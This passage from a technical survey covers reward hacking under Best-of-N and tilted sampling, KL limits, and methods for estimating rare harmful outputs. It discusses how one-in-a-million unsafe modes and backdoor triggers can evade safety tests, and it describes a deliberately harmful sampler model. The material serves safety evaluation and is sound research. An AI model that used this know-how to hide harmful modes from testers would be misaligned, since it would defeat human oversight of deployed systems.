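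1. Draw N outputs, score them, and calculate the λ that makes their average weight equal to 1.
2. Go through a batch of outputs in turn, keep each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one kept.

In the running example, the line gives the harmful mode a weight of 15, where the exponential gave it 1.2 million. The mode's share of the outputs rises from 0.0001% to only 0.0015%. In general, the method can multiply an output's probability by at most 1 + R_max/β, and this limit stays the same however large N becomes. The regret is at most of order

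√(C ε²) + βC + ε²/β,

and setting β = √(ε²/C) makes all three terms equal to √(C ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

For example, with R_max = 1, ε = 0.001 and C = 100, each term in the pessimistic sampler's regret bound is 0.01. Each of the two terms for Best-of-N is about 0.09, even at the best N, which is about 7,800. But the pessimistic sampler needs on the order of 160,000 draws for its guarantee, and with β at 0.0001, the harmful mode could still rise to 1% of the outputs. The regret bound allows this because r* cannot go below zero, so a dangerous reply counts as no worse than a useless one. If a harmful reply does a hundred times the damage of a useless one, a developer would need a larger β than the value in the theorem.

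Huang and colleagues tested four base models and four reward models on GSM8K, on mathematics and chemistry questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and on the harder mathematics set MATH. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model Phi-3-Mini, first for the pessimistic sampler and then for Best-of-N with N = 8,192:

| Task | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | Armo, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
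| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Under the weakest reward model, Best-of-N with 8,192 draws did worse than a single draw on two of the three tasks, and pessimism prevented most of this loss. With better reward models, the two methods often performed similarly, and many of the gaps were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic sampler, because the experimenters used its best β but did not tune N for Best-of-N. Huang and colleagues expected small differences here, since answers that are simply right or wrong fall under the special case in which Best-of-N is nearly optimal.

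Yu and colleagues object that this sampler is too conservative because it holds back every unusual output equally, including the good ones. Their method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies, then subtracts the network's prediction error from each reply's score as a penalty. At N = 512, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard, although the network was trained only on GSM8K problems. Choosing replies by the penalty alone gave 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so using the reward apparently lowered accuracy there. A harmful reply would escape the penalty if its features resembled those of typical replies.

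*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adapts the degree of pessimism to each prompt. It uses the sampled scores to estimate how many replies score near the top. If there are few, the method favours high scores almost as strongly as Best-of-N does, and if there are many, it moves towards the straight-line weighting. It beat fixed strategies across a range of models in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Like the stopping rule, it relies on sampled scores, so it cannot account for a mode that has not yet been sampled.

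### Soft Best-of-n approaches the tilt

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) changes only the last step of Best-of-N, the choice of the highest-scoring output. After drawing n outputs, the program returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As n grows, its output distribution approaches p*. The KL divergence from p* to this distribution is at most

log(1 + CV²/n),

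where CV is the standard deviation of the weights exp(r/β) under the base model, divided by their mean. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, CV² is at most sinh²(1/(2β)). This is 1.4 for β = 0.5 but about 300,000 for β = 1/14. The running example has a CV² of about 298,000, so it is close to the worst case.

The bound therefore falls as 1/n. The same paper presents this rate as the best possible, but the actual divergence falls as 1/n², because the error in each output's probability shrinks as 1/n and KL divergence grows with the square of small errors. With five million draws in the running example, the bound is 0.058 and the actual divergence is about 0.002.

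The harmful mode's share of the outputs under three samplers, all with a reward advantage of 14β, is:

| Draws | Best-of-N | Soft Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0015% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.0015% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.0015% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 52% | 0.0015% |
| No limit | 100% | 55% | 0.0015% |

The last column uses the same β for a different kind of penalty, so it shows how the pessimistic sampler behaves as N grows, not how it would compare after tuning. Soft Best-of-n comes closest to the target distribution, which is why it ends up returning a harmful output more than half the time.

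Tuning the temperature of soft Best-of-n with the reward's errors in mind can still limit the damage. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to one prompt and built a reward that was correct except among the top scorers, where it reversed the ranking. Even when only the top 5% were wrong, soft Best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than Best-of-N, starting at about 50 draws. But tuning requires a sample of true rewards, and a sample of 60,000 replies has only a 6% chance of containing the one-in-a-million mode. If the mode is missing, the temperature would be tuned as if the highest-scoring replies were safe.

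### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Developers commonly limit reward hacking by keeping the KL divergence from the base model small. For Best-of-N the divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of base outputs that score lower than the output returned. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N u^(N−1), and the average of log u is −1/N. The KL divergence is the average of log(N u^(N−1)), which is

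log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score. With ties, it gives only an upper bound, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes. It gives 0.19 for N = 2, 3.6 for N = 100 and 12.8 for N = 1,000,000. In the running example, where all ordinary outputs tie, the true value for N = 1,000,000 is 8.1.

Now take a policy that returns the harmful mode 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence is about

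0.01 × log(0.01/10^-6) − 0.01 = 0.08.

This KL is less than half the formula's value for Best-of-2, which can at most double the probability of any output. Yet this policy makes the harmful mode 10,000 times more common. Because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, even a ratio this large adds little if it applies to only 1% of the outputs. If each harmful output does damage D, the policy's average damage is 0.01D, and limiting the KL does not limit D.

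Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, formalized this observation for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They proved that if the rewards of base outputs are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the base model below the limit.

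The proof moves a probability of c/t to outputs with reward above t, which raises the average reward by about c. If F(t) is the base model's probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence from the base model is about (c/t) log(1/F(t)), apart from smaller terms. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows. For example, let F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.15, and raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.001% gives about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^-t, the divergence stays close to 10 in both cases.

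If the extreme rewards come from errors, the true reward need not improve. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them, and that a bounded reward rules out the extreme version. The one-in-a-million mode is a milder case because its reward is bounded, but the rare error is still large enough to matter.

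They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that scores were mostly close to Gaussian. A search for high-scoring nonsense found text with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base model. Returning it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The KL penalty works well against such improbable text. But a fluent harmful reply with probability 10^-6 has a log-probability of only −13.8, so the same penalty barely suppresses it.

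Even with light-tailed reward errors, stronger optimization does not always improve true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that true quality keeps improving as the KL penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. In their counterexample without independence, errors are large only for mediocre outputs, so selecting for extreme scores yields mediocre outputs. A harmful mode that the reward model overrates also violates independence.

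Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show what a KL limit can achieve when nothing extreme is present. In their model, the true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and someone trains the reward model on M comparisons between pairs of replies. No policy with KL divergence K can then gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. By symmetry, a KL of 0.08 can't lower the average true reward by more than 0.4σ. The second term means that extra optimisation stops helping once K reaches about log(pM), so the KL limit should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

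They tested the prediction by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and training smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its judgements. The peak true reward grew roughly as √(log M) for both Best-of-N and exponential tilting, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. These results are averages over 128 prompts, so they are unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-million failure on any one prompt.

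### Protection that lasts only while sampling is weak

Limited sampling can be an accidental safeguard, as it was for the hidden string. Suppose the harmful mode has probability 10^-6 for every prompt and a service uses Best-of-16. A user then receives a harmful reply about once in 62,500 requests. This protection lasts as long as the sampler stays the same.

It also partly explains why safety tests can pass before heavier use reveals the mode. At N = 16, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 15% chance of producing any harmful reply. If the service later handles ten million requests, about 160 replies will be harmful at the same N, or about 10,000 if the developer raises N to 1,000 because computation has become cheaper.

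A better algorithm, such as the shifted scores for linear rewards or sequential Monte Carlo with good value estimates, can remove the protection without more draws. It samples more accurately, but it doesn't correct the error in the reward.

Which view fits depends mainly on whether the deployed sampler will stay as weak as the tested one. If that is uncertain, a developer can test with far more draws than the service will use. Three million draws for one prompt have a 95% chance of including the mode, and because the flawed reward ranks it highest, a person only has to read the top-scoring output to find it. Repeating this for many prompts takes a lot of compute, and it misses harmful outputs that score only slightly above average. Another option is to limit how far the sampler can multiply any output's probability, as InferenceTimePessimism does. This limit also applies to modes that no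 test has found, but it suppresses rare good outputs just as strongly.

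## Measuring rare harmful outputs

Three million plain draws per prompt is an expensive way to check for a one-in-a-million unsafe mode. Cheaper methods start from the fact that the probability of harm is itself a normalising constant. Let the weight τ be 1 for every harmful output and 0 for every other output. Then

Z = sum over y of p(y) τ(y) = the probability that the base model produces a harmful output,

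and the tilted distribution p* is the base model conditioned on harm. The coverage is 1/Z, so rejection sampling needs 1/Z draws on average for each harmful output.

Estimating the risk is closely tied to sampling from the harmful mode. Here, the value of a partial reply is the probability that it ends up harmful. Anyone who could estimate this accurately for every partial reply could sample harmful replies at the right rates, one token at a time. Conversely, samples of harmful replies can be used to estimate Z, the probability that the base model's reply is harmful. If 30% of harmful replies begin with a token that the base model produces 0.3% of the time, starting with that token makes harm 100 times more likely. Multiplying such factors along one complete harmful reply gives 1/Z, because the probability of harm rises from Z at the start to 1 at the end.

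Plain sampling with k draws estimates Z, the probability of a harmful output, with a relative standard error of √((1 − Z)/(kZ)). If Z is 10^-4, 500 draws contain 0.05 harmful outputs on average, so about 95% of tests of this size find none. Seeing at least one harmful output with 95% probability takes about 30,000 draws, and estimating Z with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million.

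### Reweighting samples from another distribution

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, in which harm is more common. It then corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) gives

Z = sum over y of q(y) × [p(y) τ(y)/q(y)],

which is the average of p(y)τ(y)/q(y) over outputs drawn from q. The estimate from k draws is therefore

Ẑ = (1/k) × the sum of p(yᵢ) τ(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

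Each harmful output sampled from q contributes its probability under p divided by its probability under q, and each harmless output contributes zero. The estimate is correct on average if q gives positive probability to every harmful output that p can produce.

For its variance, note that p(y)τ(y) = Z p*(y), so each term equals Z p*(y)/q(y). The average of (p*/q)² under q is 1 + χ²(p*‖q), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so

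variance of Ẑ / Z² = χ²(p*‖q)/k.

If q is the base model, χ² is 1/Z − 1, which gives the plain-sampling error above. If q is p*, χ² is zero and a single draw gives Z exactly, but computing p*(y) already requires Z. Useful proposals fall between these two cases. For example, if q produces harmful outputs 10% of the time, in the same proportions as p*, then χ² is 9, and 500 draws estimate a risk of 10^-4 with a relative error of about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 draws for the same precision.

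### A less safe copy of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by modifying a copy of the tested model to give harmful replies more often. They draw replies from the copy and reweight them by their probabilities under the original. This method requires access to the model's internals.

They first showed how much a single reply can miss. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without any added tricks to get round the models' safeguards. A smaller model trained to grade such replies decided which ones were harmful. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, first when the model always chose its most probable next token and then over 10,000 random replies:

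| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grader errors could inflate the last column. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests that never produce a harmful reply would appear to fail. The result for Olmo suggests a lower error rate, at most about 2 in 100,000 if errors are equally likely on every request. Even at that rate, errors would account for a fifth of a measured risk of 10^-4.

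A stronger modification makes harmful replies more common but less like those of the original model, which raises the variance. Angell and colleagues therefore considered many versions, including blends of the modified and original models and hybrids in which the modified copy writes only the opening. They estimated the KL divergence from p* to q for each version on a tenth of the requests, then applied the version with the smallest estimate to all of them.

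To validate the method, they compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with those from 10,000 plain samples. The estimates generally agreed for all five models. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities near 10^-4. In tests of flattery and invented facts with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped most with flattery, which was rarer.

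The comparison is much weaker at 10^-4 than at higher probabilities. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a 95% interval for the true risk of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. One harmful reply gives an interval of about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, which spans a factor of 220. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 plain samples. If the true risk is 10^-4, this removes 37% of requests, and the plain estimates for the rest average about 1.6 × 10^-4, so even a perfect method would appear to underestimate the risk. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, far below anything plain sampling could check.

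### Rare inputs instead of rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a random input leads a model to output one particular token. The models always choose the most probable next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. The inputs come from eight simple distributions, such as strings of Spanish or Python tokens, with each token drawn independently.

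The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each distribution. They selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

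Two importance-sampling methods have been tried. The first adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the model's score for the target token. The second tilts the distribution over whole inputs by the same score and samples from the tilted distribution with a Metropolis–Hastings chain, so it captures effects that depend on combinations of tokens.

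Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model produces a target output without having to find an input that produces it. It records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates the target's probability under that distribution. The better version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. With 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, but they are realistic only if the two parts are independent.

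The measure of error was x − ln x − 1, where x is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The average errors were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
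| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and its Markov chain version overtook the other version as the models grew. But an error of 1.48 corresponds to every estimate being about four times too low or eleven times too high. The scores are also somewhat better than a developer could expect, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to true probabilities, which a developer would not have. They needed an adjustment because many raw estimates were zero, which makes the error infinite.

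*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces this measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. This choice changes how the methods rank. Recombining activations tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, so it does well when underestimates are penalized heavily, as they might be in an audit for catastrophic failures.

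Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it can work where searching cannot. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash whose 256 output bits look random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of that string's probability, 2^-256. This is consistent with the link between estimating and sampling, because the estimate is the same however the input begins and so can't guide the choice of opening.

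### From tested prompts to a whole deployment

A deployed model receives far more prompts than anyone can test, and small changes in wording affect the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and not trying to defeat safeguards. Phi-4's estimated risk for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original and 19% for the worst rewrite. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, but plain sampling confirmed the general effect. On 100 requests, with 100 replies each, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 5% for the originals to 31% for the worst rewrites with Phi-4, and from 11% to 61% with Llama-3.1-8B.

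If a fraction F of prompts have a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewrites and predicted the other 70% well. They appear to have split the rewrites at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both groups and make the prediction easier. The formula also gives zero when no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

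Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory to extrapolate beyond the tested prompts. For each prompt, they measure the probability u of the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score s = −log(−log u). For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score above s is roughly linear in s when s is large. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

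The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log u for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has u = 10^-6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has u = 10^-4, the factor is 2/3. The forecast for u is about 0.002 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

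The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's output probabilities. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. Importance sampling could estimate these whole-reply risks with far fewer samples.

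The method assumes that deployment prompts resemble the tested ones and that the scores of the ten riskiest prompts can be extrapolated to rarer, riskier ones. A backdoor violates the second assumption. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest scores would not reveal it.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

A rare event can be easier to measure as a series of less rare ones. If a score increases as samples get closer to the event, the event's probability is the product of the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. An event with probability 10^-6 might need six levels, each reached by one in ten samples from the previous level. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples per level estimate the product with a relative error of about 23%. Drawing 6,000 samples directly would give a 0.6% chance of seeing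 the event.

After each level, the program discards the samples that failed and copies the rest, as in sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies this to the internal activations of the small transformers that Wu and Hilton studied, moving the copies by a Markov chain so that they do not stay identical. When underestimates and overestimates count about equally, this method did better than recombined activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. It samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method needs no modified copy of the model because it samples only from the original,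 periodically shifting effort towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in harm. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety tasks.

The most precise results so far are for weather. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a diffusion model produces an output in which a quantity such as temperature exceeds a threshold. A weight that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold has no gradient to guide the model, so they replace it with a smooth curve. They steer the particles along this curve, record how much the steering changed each particle's probability, and resample. Finally, they count only the particles past the threshold, weighting each one to cancel the effects of the steering and the smoothing. A poor choice of curve increases the variance of the estimate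 but does not bias it.

They first used a mixture of seven Gaussians, for which the exact answer is known. With 1,000 particles, the relative error stayed roughly constant as the event's probability fell from 0.7% to 0.0014%. Then they used a climate emulator, a diffusion model trained on the output of a physical climate simulation, to estimate how often the Pacific Northwest has an extremely hot and dry July. About ten million plain samples supplied the reference values:

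| Reference probability | Estimate divided by reference | Relative error of one run | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^-3 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 2.1 × 10^-4 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.4 × 10^-5 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The last reference value is based on about 139 events, so it is uncertain by about 8%, and the estimate agrees with it to within that uncertainty. The estimates describe the distribution the emulator produces when run with a finite number of steps, which differs slightly from the distribution it was trained to represent. Subedi and colleagues found that this difference matters more for rarer events.

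Steering sampling towards harmful text is harder than steering it towards extreme temperatures. Temperature rises gradually towards its threshold, so intermediate values can guide the sampling. A harmful reply may look ordinary until late in the text, and there may be no single score that rises gradually towards every kind of harm.

### Half the risk with a narrow interval

Suppose a model has two unsafe modes, A and B, each with probability 5 × 10^-5, so the true risk is 10^-4. A proposal produces outputs from mode A half the time and ordinary outputs otherwise. Each harmful output it draws has weight 5 × 10^-5/0.5 = 10^-4. With 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is about 5 × 10^-5 with a standard error of 2.2 × 10^-6. The 95% interval is narrow, from about 4.6 × 10^-5 to 5.4 × 10^-5, but the true risk is twice the estimate because the proposal never samples mode B.

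This is consistent with the proof that the estimate is correct on average. If the proposal gives mode B a probability of 10^-9, an output from B has a weight of 5 × 10^-5/10^-9 = 50,000. A run of 500 samples has one chance in two million of drawing such an output, and would then estimate the probability of harm as about 100, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Averaged over all runs, these rare overestimates contribute exactly the half that the other runs miss. The true standard error is 0.07, about 30,000 times the reported one, but this cannot be detected from a run that never draws from B.

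The effective sample size doesn't help either. All the harmful samples have the same weight, so it is at its maximum, 250 out of 250. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proves more generally that if a sampler reproduces part of the target exactly and misses the rest, its effective sample size is perfect however much it misses. The estimate of Z is then correct on average only for the part of the target that the sampler covers. In one of the paper's tests, the sampler missed 87% of the target, but its effective sample size was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

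Physicists encountered this problem earlier. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) points out that an effective sample size computed from the model's own samples cannot detect missing modes. A version computed from samples of the target can, but a tester does not have those samples. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) adds that if the model assigns a mode a tiny probability, the effect in practice is the same as assigning it zero, because a sample of realistic size will not include that mode.

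Blending the proposal with the original model limits the error from large weights if each whole reply is drawn from one or the other. If half the replies come from the original model, no weight can exceed 2, so a single output from B can't produce an estimate of 100. But 250 replies from the original model have only about a 1% chance of including one from B. Angell and colleagues blend at each token, which gives a much weaker guarantee because the limit on the weight doubles with each token in a half-and-half blend. Their comparison with plain sampling also might not reveal that an estimate for a single request misses half the risk. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with any risk between 0.0005 and 0.0018, so an error of a factor of two could go undetected. A consistent shortfall across many requests would be easier to see.

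### Checks that can find a missing mode

One check is to build several proposals by different methods, then compute the probability of each proposal's harmful outputs under the others. Suppose a second proposal covers only mode B. It also gives an estimate of 5 × 10^-5, so the two estimates appear to confirm each other, but a single output from B has a weight of 50,000 under the first proposal, which shows that the first proposal undersamples B. The tester can then pool the samples and weight each one by its probability under the model divided by the average of its probabilities under the two proposals, which gives the correct 10^-4. This fails if both proposals miss the same harmful outputs, as they might if their designers used the same examples of harm.

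Testers can also check a measurement method by planting an event of known probability. One team trains a copy of the model to produce an unusual type of reply that always starts with a particular token, which no other replies start with. The model's probability for that first token is then the exact frequency of the event. A second team, which does not know what was planted, tries to measure it. If their method finds nine of ten such events, it probably finds most similar modes. The result is weaker evidence about modes that are harder to find than the planted ones.

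The third check is a large plain sample. About 60,000 draws have a 95% chance of including an output from mode B. Counting harmful outputs is a weak test even with 100,000 draws. The expected count is five under the faulty estimate and ten under the true risk, but a count with an expected value of five reaches ten or more about 3% of the time by chance. Computing the probability of each harmful output under the proposal is a much stronger test, because one output from B is enough to reveal the error.

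Plain sampling can also set an upper limit on the risk. If k plain draws contain no harmful output, the risk is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. Without further assumptions about the modes its proposal misses, importance sampling can give only a lower limit. Its estimate is never negative and its average is at most the true risk Z, so it exceeds 20Z at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 5 × 10^-5 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the risk is at least 2.5 × 10^-6, whatever the proposal missed.

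For continuous outputs, Xu proposes searching for the modes directly. His program starts from many random points and climbs from each to the nearest peak of the target. It estimates each peak's share of the probability from its height and curvature, then compares that share with the sampler's. On test problems with known answers, it measured the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. But one search found only four of eight peaks, even with more starting points, and the estimate was wrong by 0.29. The method doesn't apply directly to text, which has no smooth landscape to climb.

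He also proved that no such check can be conclusive. For any finite set of points a program examines, two targets exist that look the same at every point, to machine precision, even though the sampler misses almost none of one and almost all of the other. This is the hidden-string problem again, except that the tester is now trying to prove that no hidden string exists.

### Training against the outputs a sampler finds

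A sampler that finds rare harmful outputs can also help remove them. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, so progress slows as bad outputs become rare. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to sample from a distribution tilted toward low reward, p(y) exp(−r(y)/β). At each step, the main model learns from its own outputs as usual, and the training also lowers the probability of the bad outputs that the second model finds. The second model is trained using the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to its own, which heavily penalises missing modes.

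The first test was small enough for exact calculation. A small language model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs but then stalled. The new method reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

In larger tests, with models of 135 million and about a billion parameters and 20,000 prompts, the method gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because all methods used the same total number of samples. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated prompts, though that test used only ten prompts. Zhao and colleagues caution that bad outputs may be hard for the second model to find when the main model is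 already well trained, and that the second model is harmful by design and dangerous if leaked.

Wu and Hilton observe that minimising an importance-sampling estimate of risk is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for failures and train on them. If a developer uses the same proposal for training and measurement, the measured risk can fall much more than the true risk. In the example with modes A and B, suppose training makes mode A a hundred times rarer and leaves B unchanged. The measured risk falls from 5 × 10^-5 to 5 × 10^-7, while the true risk falls only from 10^-4 to about 5 × 10^-5. To detect this, the developer needs a proposal that was not used in training, or enough plain samples to find mode B.
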